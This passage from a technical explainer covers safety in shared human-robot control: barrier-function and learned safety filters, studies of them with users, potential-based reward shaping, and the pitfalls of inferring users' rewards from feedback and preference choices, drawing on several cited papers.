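The filter needs a model of the dynamics to compute ḣ. A real drone's motors change its speed first and its position only later, so the command may not affect ḣ. Designers then have to use a condition on the second derivative, such as ḧ ≥ −k₁h − k₂ḣ, and the model has to predict accelerations.

Motors also have limits. A drone flying at 5 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the wall, no command can prevent a collision, even though its current position is safe. The safe set must exclude such states. Ames and colleagues describe doing this by simulating an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, from each state and using the smallest clearance along the way as h.

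With several obstacles, there may be no command that satisfies every condition. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) note in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* that many barrier methods handle this with slack variables, which let the filter violate a condition but penalize the violation. Adding a slack variable to a safety condition therefore turns it from a constraint back into a penalty.

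Chaubey and colleagues use another kind of filter, based on a robust controlled invariant set. From every state in this set, some allowed command keeps the robot inside it at the next step despite any disturbance within stated bounds. A program computes such sets in advance, one for each side of each obstacle. During use, the filter picks the command nearest to the user's that keeps the next state in a suitable set, and the user's steering determines the side. In a maze with five rectangular obstacles, filtering took 1.8 milliseconds per step on average, although the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of sides.

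### Filters tested with people

Sixty-six people steered a simulated robot through that maze with a joystick, once with the filter and once without. More than three-quarters rarely used a joystick. With the filter on, the robot never collided with anything. Participants also finished faster with it, even though Chaubey and colleagues excluded collisions and restarts from the unassisted times. Several participants explained why in their comments. One took slow routes without the filter, ready to stop at any moment, and chose shorter, more aggressive routes with it.

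With the filter, participants rated the task as less demanding and agreed more strongly that the robot had followed their actions accurately, even though only the filter altered their commands. They may have judged control by whether the robot went where they wanted. People who used the filter first took longer when they later steered alone, which suggests they had come to rely on it.

The lack of collisions in simulation is weak evidence of safety elsewhere, because the simulated robot moved exactly as the filter's equations predicted. Chaubey and colleagues therefore also tested a real arm, which carried a 19-millimetre peg through 32-millimetre passages. They measured how far noise, delay and model errors could push the arm, and used the result, 3 millimetres either way, as the disturbance bound. The arm completed five trials without a collision. The guarantee depends on that bound, on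 known linear dynamics, and on describing every obstacle as a flat-sided shape.

A filter can also learn the effect of commands from experience. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a car-racing simulator whose equations they treated as unknown. It learns a safety value:

Q_safe(x, u) = min{g(x), max over u′ of Q_safe(x′, u′)}

Here g is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller, and x′ is the next state. This action value keeps the smallest margin g along the way, so later gains can't make up for a crash as they can when ordinary action values add up rewards. If the best possible driving from some state gives margins of 3, 1, −0.2 and 5 metres, that state's safety value is −0.2.

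The filter considers only commands whose safety value is at least a set fraction of the highest available value, and executes the one closest to the driver's command. This resembles the 2018 tolerance rule, except that a safety value of zero marks the edge of the safe set rather than the worst available action, so one disastrous option doesn't loosen the test.

Oh and colleagues compared this filter with no filter and with a last-resort filter, which waits until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then takes over completely. Eighty-three people each drove under one of the three conditions. With the new filter, failures were close to zero and significantly rarer than with no filter, but the reduction in collisions with the other car was not statistically significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

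Drivers felt significantly more in control with the new filter than with the last-resort one, even though the new filter was active for more of the driving time (30.3% versus 19.7%). Its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 versus 0.305). Tan and colleagues had used fewer interventions as a proxy for a better experience, but in this study the size and abruptness of interventions seem to have mattered more than their frequency.

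The learned filter has no formal guarantee unless someone verifies the learned values, which Oh and colleagues did not attempt. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million steps, during which a program drove the car into dangerous situations by design. Designers can do that in a simulator but hardly with a real car, so the method still needs a realistic simulator even though it doesn't need a written model of the dynamics.

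Safety filters don't necessarily combine well with help towards a goal. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), shared autonomy with a barrier led to fewer collisions than other shared-autonomy modes, but people had the fewest collisions with the barrier alone. Some preferred no assistance, and others preferred shared autonomy with the barrier.

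### Learning how strongly to intervene

Users differ in how early and how firmly they want a system to react. Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, learn this preference from a replay. Their system uses a barrier function to compute the safe command nearest to the user's. The robot still follows the user's command, but the control stick pushes back with a force proportional to the difference between the two commands. The barrier therefore serves only as a warning, and a user who pushes through the force can still crash.

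After a flight, the user watches the recording, feels the forces again, and makes them stronger or weaker at a few moments. The program spreads these changes smoothly over neighbouring moments. It then adjusts k₁ and k₂ in the barrier condition to bring the computed forces closer to the ones the user asked for. These two numbers determine when the force begins and how quickly it grows.

On 358 moments from one simulated flight, learning a single pair of numbers reduced the mean squared error in the force by 19%, and learning a separate pair for each of two object types reduced it by 23%. Zhang and Tron measured the error on the same flight they had learned from, so the result shows how well the model fits a preference, not whether it holds on a new flight. They also flew a real drone after the user had asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a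 third. The forces changed as requested, but Zhang and Tron have yet to run a full user study.

A filter that executes the safe command could learn the same preference without letting the user move the boundary. In the wall example, doubling k from 1 to 2 lets the drone approach at 1 metre per second instead of 0.5 when it is 1 metre from the wall, but it still has to stop half a metre away. At the fastest permitted approach, it would also have to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 2 when it is 2.5 metres from the wall. Designers would therefore have to limit the user's choice of k to values the motors can handle.

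### Penalty, constraint or filter

| Method | What it guarantees | What designers must know | Room for the user's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the sum | No limit on collisions | What a collision should cost compared with everything else | Unlimited, so feedback can outweigh safety |
| Limit on an average | An acceptable average, if training succeeds and real use resembles it | A measurable cost, an acceptable level and a realistic pilot for training | Any policy within the limit, including one that uses up the allowed risk |
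| Filter with a known model | A safe state at every step, while the model and its bounds hold | Dynamics, motor limits, disturbances and obstacles | Any behaviour inside the safe set |
| Learned filter | Nothing formal without verification | A measure of distance from failure, and a simulator | Any behaviour that the filter rates as safe |

Designers can use these methods together. A drone could have a penalty for tilting, where an occasional lapse does little harm, and a filter to avoid walls and people. The filter should act last, after the copilot has chosen its action. Then, even if a learned residual reward led the copilot to favor a close pass, the drone would still keep its distance. If the copilot learns while the filter is running, the program should store the command the robot executed, because that command led to the reward.

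A filter also prevents the robot from satisfying some of the user's wishes. If the pilot wants a close-up from 30 centimetres and the barrier keeps the drone half a metre away, feedback cannot make the drone take that picture. Designers can still learn from the feedback that pilots want it, and then decide whether the barrier needs to be so wide.

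## Assumptions behind the split and how they fail

A safety filter can keep a drone half a metre from every wall, but it doesn't help the copilot work out what the pilot wants. The copilot learns that from the reward, and splitting the reward into R_general + R_feedback assumes a lot about both terms and the user.

### One penalty for every purpose

Adding the known and learned rewards assumes that a known penalty counts the same whatever the user is trying to do. A pilot might usually film a warehouse but one day use the drone to carry an inhaler across it to a colleague who can't breathe. If arriving earns 100 points and speed penalties subtract 40 for a fast flight and 10 for a slow one, the slow flight scores higher, 90 to 60, whether the drone is filming or delivering the inhaler.

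R_feedback can depend on anything, so the formula could represent the difference if the pilot gave fast flights more than 30 extra points in an emergency. A pilot with a single button can't do that. They could mark a slow delivery as a failure, which would reduce its total to −10, but the copilot would still have to recognise the next emergency from the pilot's commands. A switch that lets the pilot lower the speed penalty before take-off would be more reliable, but designers would have to foresee which penalties depend on circumstances. A learned residual like Cao and colleagues' could find some of these dependencies by itself, but only if its inputs show that there is an emergency.

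The known term also has to suit every user. Reddy and colleagues chose one they expected to do so, which is plausible within one task but not across tasks. Touching a person is a collision for a drone, but a feeding robot has to put a spoon in someone's mouth, and a dressing robot has to pull a sleeve along someone's arm. Suppose designers reuse a penalty of 5 points for each step in contact with a person, and a mouthful takes 25 such steps. The feeding robot would lose 125 points to earn a success reward of 100, so it scores higher by holding the spoon in front of the person's mouth.

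Designers can penalise force instead of contact, as Sha and colleagues did for parts that have to touch. But the acceptable force varies between people, and between healthy skin and a burn on the same person. The formula can stay the same for everyone, but someone has to set the force limit for each user, so this part of the known term depends on information about the user.

### Rewards that only guide learning

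The distance penalty is meant to guide the copilot towards the pad, but few pilots care how far the drone is from the pad halfway through a flight. Because the copilot maximises the sum of the rewards, it treats the penalty as part of the goal.

Suppose a drone is 3 metres from the pad, moves 1 metre per step, and loses 1 point per metre of remaining distance after each step. Someone is standing on the pad, and the pilot wants the drone to hover for 10 steps until the person moves. The pilot gives 20 points for landing after the wait and nothing for landing at once. Landing at once totals −2 − 1 − 0 = −3. Waiting loses 30 points during the hover and 3 during the approach, so it totals 20 − 30 − 3 = −13. The copilot therefore flies straight at the person, because landing at once has the higher total.

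Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing its best policy. The extra reward has to be the change in some function of the state, Φ, called a potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

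In the example, let Φ be minus the distance to the pad, with no discounting. The drone earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer, loses 1 for each metre it moves away, and earns nothing for hovering. Both flights earn 3 points this way, so landing at once totals 3 and waiting totals 23. The difference is the pilot's 20 points. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes the same contrast between direct shaping, which gives the robot the current value of Φ at every step, and potential-based shaping, which rewards it for increasing Φ.

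The proof starts from the action values. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal action values. What remains is the same equation for the task with F added, so

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − Φ(s)

The value of every action in a given state falls by the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Shaping of this kind also wouldn't affect the 2018 tolerance rule once the copilot had learned accurate values, because adding the same amount to every action value doesn't change the rule's result.

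Without discounting, the theorem holds only if all flights end at the same potential. A drone that crashes 3 metres from the pad therefore receives the same 3 points as one that lands on it, so designers need a separate penalty to discourage crashes.

Other forms of guidance can go badly wrong. Klassen quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm of a program learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a football robot that earns points for reaching the ball, so it touches the ball repeatedly without trying to score. Ng and colleagues also proved, as a converse, that unless designers know more about the task, any other kind of change to the reward can make the best policy worse in some task, except multiplying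 the whole reward by a positive number.

Penalties for real harm should not take the potential-based form. With a potential of −100 for touching a person, the drone would lose 100 points on contact and get them back when it moved away. Designers therefore have to decide whether each known term describes something that matters, such as hitting someone, or only helps the copilot learn, as the drone's distance penalty seems to.

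Shaping may also help less than designers expect. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its usefulness depends on the learner's initial action values and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective. Parr notes that shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to using Φ as the learner's initial estimate of each state's value. A pretrained copilot that already heads for the pad may therefore gain little from a distance term.

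### Double counting and scale

If designers put the crash penalty in the known term, as Schaff and Walter did, and users also press "fail" after a crash, both terms penalise the same event.

For example, suppose a success earns 100 points and a crash has a known penalty of 100. A slow route always succeeds but loses 25 points for time, so it is worth 75. A fast route succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, so it is worth 90 − 10 = 80, and the copilot takes it. If the user's "fail" after a crash subtracts another 100 points, the fast route is worth only 70 and the copilot takes the slow one. The designers didn't choose this extra caution, though some might welcome it, and it would disappear with a user who never presses "fail".

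To prevent this, designers can define the button more narrowly, as "the camera showed what I wanted" instead of "the flight succeeded". But users would have to remember that definition while looking at a broken drone, so it would be safer for the program not to ask for a judgement after a crash.

The two terms also need a common scale, which the person pressing the button never sees. Designers might set a success at 100 points because that worked in a small room. If a drone starts 3 metres from the pad and moves 10 centimetres per step, a penalty of 1 point per metre per step adds up to about 44 points on a direct flight. In a hall where it starts 30 metres away, the total is about 4,500. Hovering at that starting point for four extra steps to get the right view would lose about 120 points, more than the 100 gained from the pilot's approval. The potential-based form removes this problem because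 its total grows only in proportion to the starting distance and doesn't depend on the route. For penalties that represent real harm, designers have to recheck the balance in each new setting or turn the penalty into a limit.

### Judgements about the whole flight

Q-learning assumes that the reward for a step depends only on that step, but a pilot who presses a button after landing is likely to judge the whole flight. Suppose a pilot marks a landing as a failure whenever the drone wobbled on the way, which happens on three flights out of ten. All ten flights end in the same state, so the copilot learns that this state is worth 70 points on average. It doesn't learn to avoid wobbling, because once the drone is level again, its sensor readings are the same as on a smooth flight and the network gives it the same value.

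Designers can correct this by adding the largest tilt so far to the copilot's input. That makes the pilot's judgement a function of the state again, but designers have to guess what the pilot remembers about a flight.

Judgements also change over time. People get tired, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that they rate the same action differently as the program improves. A pilot on the thirtieth flight may accept a view they would have rejected on the third. Shekhar and colleagues allow for some of this by adding the person's level of attention and how much authority each party has to the state, so the person's evaluation of a proposal can depend on both. They prove that the result is still an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard planning methods work. Since attention is hard to observe, a copilot could instead record the flight number and the time since the last break as rough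 indicators of fatigue.

### Different goals, same commands

The copilot can learn a user's private goal only if that goal affects what the user does. Suppose one pilot wants to watch the door, and another wants to watch the light switch just beside it. Both turn clockwise and release the key at about the same point, so their commands don't indicate which view is right. If the two goals are equally common and a correct view earns 100 points, the copilot can't average more than 50 by choosing one view, however many flights it trains on. The feedback shows that a view was wrong only after the flight ends.

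The copilot learns a user's goal slowly when users with different goals give similar commands. If a clockwise press is 1.2 times as likely from someone who wants the door as from someone who doesn't, it takes 17 clockwise presses in a row to raise the copilot's estimated probability that the user wants the door from 50% to 95%.

If the difference lies in the order or timing of the commands, memory can help, and Reddy and colleagues suggest giving the copilot several previous frames as input or adding recurrent connections to its network. If there is no difference, the user needs another way to communicate, such as a spoken word or a key for each object. Designers can also leave the ambiguous part of the task to the user. The drone's copilot did this by always passing the pilot's command through while a key was down, so the pilot could keep adjusting the camera until the view was right.

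### Users who change as the copilot learns

As people get used to a copilot, the flights it has stored go out of date.

Suppose a pilot presses "descend" to land and gives no vertical command when they want to hover. After 20 flights, the pilot notices that the copilot descends without being told to and stops pressing the key. In the stored flights, the absence of a "descend" command still means the pilot wants to hover, so further training teaches the copilot to stay in the air. The pilot then has to start pressing the key again, just as newer flights have begun to teach the copilot the pilot's new habit. After 30 flights, two-thirds of the stored flights still reflect the old habit.

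The program can discard old flights sooner, but with only 30 flights per person it has few to spare. Another approach is to freeze the copilot for several flights while the pilot gets used to it, then train the copilot on those flights. This slows training but gives the program data about how the pilot behaves with the current copilot. Reddy and colleagues propose, but did not try, modelling the user's adaptation explicitly, which they think could also help researchers prove that training converges.

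### Several rewards can explain the same choices

A robot doesn't have to infer a value it receives from a button, but when it infers the user's reward from choices between clips, many different rewards can explain the same choices. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would recover it, or at least recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour.

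Suppose two 50-step clips total 10 and 13 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the better one 95% of the time. Adding 0.5 points to every step raises the totals to 35 and 38 but leaves the probability at 95%, so the extra half-point can't be inferred from these choices. In use, however, it can favor hovering over landing, because landing ends the flight. A drone that hovers for 250 more steps collects 125 points from the extra half-point, more than a reward of 100 for landing.

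Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when flights from the same state can have different lengths, choices between equal-length clips based on total reward may not identify the right reward function. If people compared whole flights of different lengths, an extra half-point per step would change the totals by different amounts and affect the choices.

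The scale of the reward is also uncertain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it depends on how consistently people choose. Someone who picks the better of two clips 95% of the time appears to value the difference at 3 points, and someone who picks it 73% of the time, at 1 point. Both may want the same thing equally, and the second person may have been less attentive. When a program adds these inferred rewards to a collision penalty, the attentive person's wishes count three times as much against safety.

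*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general way to analyse such cases by identifying which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data the same and which changes an application can tolerate. Doubling an inferred reward doesn't change the best policy if a program uses that reward alone, but it can if the program adds a known penalty. The split therefore requires more precise information about the user's reward than using that reward alone would. The paper also discusses earlier findings that data from several tasks reduce the ambiguity. In shared control, designers could ask about the same wish in settings with different known penalties, for example whether the pilot would still want the view if it took a longer or rougher flight.

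The inferred term, or residual, also absorbs errors in the known term. Suppose designers penalise a drone 8 points for each tilt when the correct penalty is 3. If people's choices reflect the correct penalty, the residual learns to add 5 points per tilt, and the sum is right. If the designers later correct the penalty to 3 but keep the residual, the drone gains 2 points per tilt. They have to refit the residual whenever they change the known term, and they shouldn't read the residual as a description of what the user likes.

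### The model of choice changes the learned reward

Even with unlimited choices from users, a program may learn the wrong reward if its model of how people choose is wrong. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. In the usual model, people compare the sum of rewards within each clip. The first clip has no penalties and the second has one for the scrape, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first, although most would probably prefer the second.

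Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving. When actions have predictable results, it is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end))

V* is the expected return from a state under the best policy. With invented numbers, the first clip starts in a state worth 0, has no penalties and ends in a state worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts in a state worth −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It has a 5-point penalty for the scrape and ends in a state worth 0, so its regret is 0.

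Suppose people choose by regret, but the program models them as comparing the total reward in each clip. When someone prefers a clip with a scrape to one without, the program may infer that the person likes scrapes. In a safety-related task, this would weaken the penalty that the person's choice should have supported.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. They also collected people's choices in a grid world, a simple simulated task on a board of squares. Regret predicted those choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned using regret led to policies that matched people's interests better. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good driving, but a new pilot who doesn't know how far a drone travels while braking may not see that a clip is about to end in a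 crash.

A wrong model of choice sometimes does less damage. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, note that when people choose by regret, a program that assumes they compare sums of reward approximately learns the advantage of each action under the best policy, and that maximising this advantage still leads to the right behaviour. Ng and colleagues' theorem suggests that the learned advantage could also be combined with a known penalty. The optimal advantage differs from the true reward only by a potential-based term with Φ = V*, so adding the same penalty to either leads to the same best policy. However, the program must learn the advantage accurately, and choices between clips of equal length still can't reveal whether the same extra amount has been added to the reward at every step.

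### Corrections that no feature explains

A program that infers rewards as weights on a list of features, as MEReQ does, can also infer the wrong reward if the user cares about something that isn't on the list. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a desk, and its only features are the cup's height and the length of the path. The user pushes the arm sideways and slightly upwards so that the cup won't pass over a laptop. The robot has no feature for the laptop, so it may infer that the user wants the cup higher everywhere.

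In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had the robot check whether any of its features could explain a correction. A mostly sideways push is an inefficient way to raise a cup, so the robot treats it as weak evidence about height and changes its weights less. In a study with people and a real arm, this reduced how much the robot learned by mistake. But the robot still doesn't learn what the user did want, so the user has to correct the arm again the next time it approaches the laptop, unless designers add the missing feature.

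### Shared safety inferred from a crowd

All of this assumes someone has already divided the reward into known and personal parts. Lin and Brown study the case where nobody has. In their setting, the designers have a new task's reward, which leaves out safety, and a set of choices made by many people with different goals. None of the choices is labeled as being about safety or not. Lin and Brown point out that earlier methods for learning safety limits need either the task reward behind the data or separate labels for each objective.

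They still assume that each person's reward is a sum:

r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

Here z stands for a person's hidden goals. Lin and Brown acknowledge that a reward can be divided in more than one way and choose to treat safety as the shared part. This part is −K for an unsafe action and 0 for any other.

If K > 2L · max|r_user|, where L is the number of steps in a clip, everyone prefers any safe clip to any unsafe one, whatever their goals. For 50-step clips and personal rewards between −1 and 1 per step, K must exceed 100. A reward model fitted to unlimited choices would then rank every safe clip above every unsafe one.

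Lin and Brown found two problems with adding this model to the new task's reward. The result depends heavily on the weight given to each part, and the model also contains the goals of whoever supplied most of the choices. They proved that a group with a large enough share of the data determines the whole ranking. In one test, the largest group supplied ten times as much data as the others and preferred a target speed of 0 to a target speed of 5. The learned reward favoured slow movement as well as safety.

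Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. An encoder network summarises a person's goals, based on a set of their choices, as a short list of numbers, z′. The program then learns a policy, called a skill, for each value of z′. For a new task, a second policy picks a skill at every step based on the state. It is trained only on the new task's reward, with a penalty for picking unusual values of z′, and it can act only through the skills. If every skill avoids unsafe actions, any sequence of them does too.

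They tested two versions on six simulated tasks, in which robots had to reach a target, run in a circle or move at a certain speed without entering forbidden areas or exceeding limits. In the table, a task reward of 1 equals that of a program that knew the true safety reward, and a safety cost of 1 equals that of a program that ignored safety.

| What the program learned from | Task reward | Safety cost |
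|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and the true safety reward | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from choices about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed choices, with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills based on rewards learned from mixed choices | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from mixed choices | 0.92 | 0.02 |

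Combining skills removed nearly all the violations and kept more than nine-tenths of the task reward. The program that learned from choices about safety alone did even better, which suggests that a clear division is still useful when someone can provide it. These results are averages, and combining skills did less well when robots had to reach a target. On that task, skills based on learned rewards had a safety cost of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for adding the rewards with equal weights.

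Skills were less affected than added rewards when one group supplied most of the data. With added rewards, the average safety cost across all tested weights rose from 0.35 to 0.45, and the average task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93. With skills, neither average changed by more than about 0.02. Lin and Brown also ran a small language test in which a program chose between two replies about pets, some of them harmful. A program trained only on the task chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. With skills, it never chose a harmful reply, but its task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

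In these experiments, software rather than people labelled every comparison using the true rewards, so everyone in the simulated crowd agreed about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the labels at random, the robots became less safe but earned about the same task reward, so designers who watched only the task reward would not notice the problem.

The method assumes that whatever a crowd agrees on is what matters for safety, rather than starting from a given split. But people may also agree about things unrelated to safety. If everyone who supplied choices disliked jerky movement, every skill would be smooth, and a robot that had to brake hard to avoid a child might have no skill for it. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the skills have to be varied enough for the new task. They also show that switching between skills can break a limit on total harm. If one skill causes one unit of harm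 only at the first step and another only at the second, each stays within a limit of one unit, but a robot that switches between them can cause two.

Agreement is weaker still when people accept different amounts of risk. Lin and Brown show that the crowd then agrees only on the most permissive limit. If three users of a feeding robot accept up to 2, 5 and 10 seconds of firm contact per meal, contact must exceed 10 seconds before all three object. The user who accepts only 2 seconds needs a personal limit, which the robot can learn only from that user or someone who knows them.
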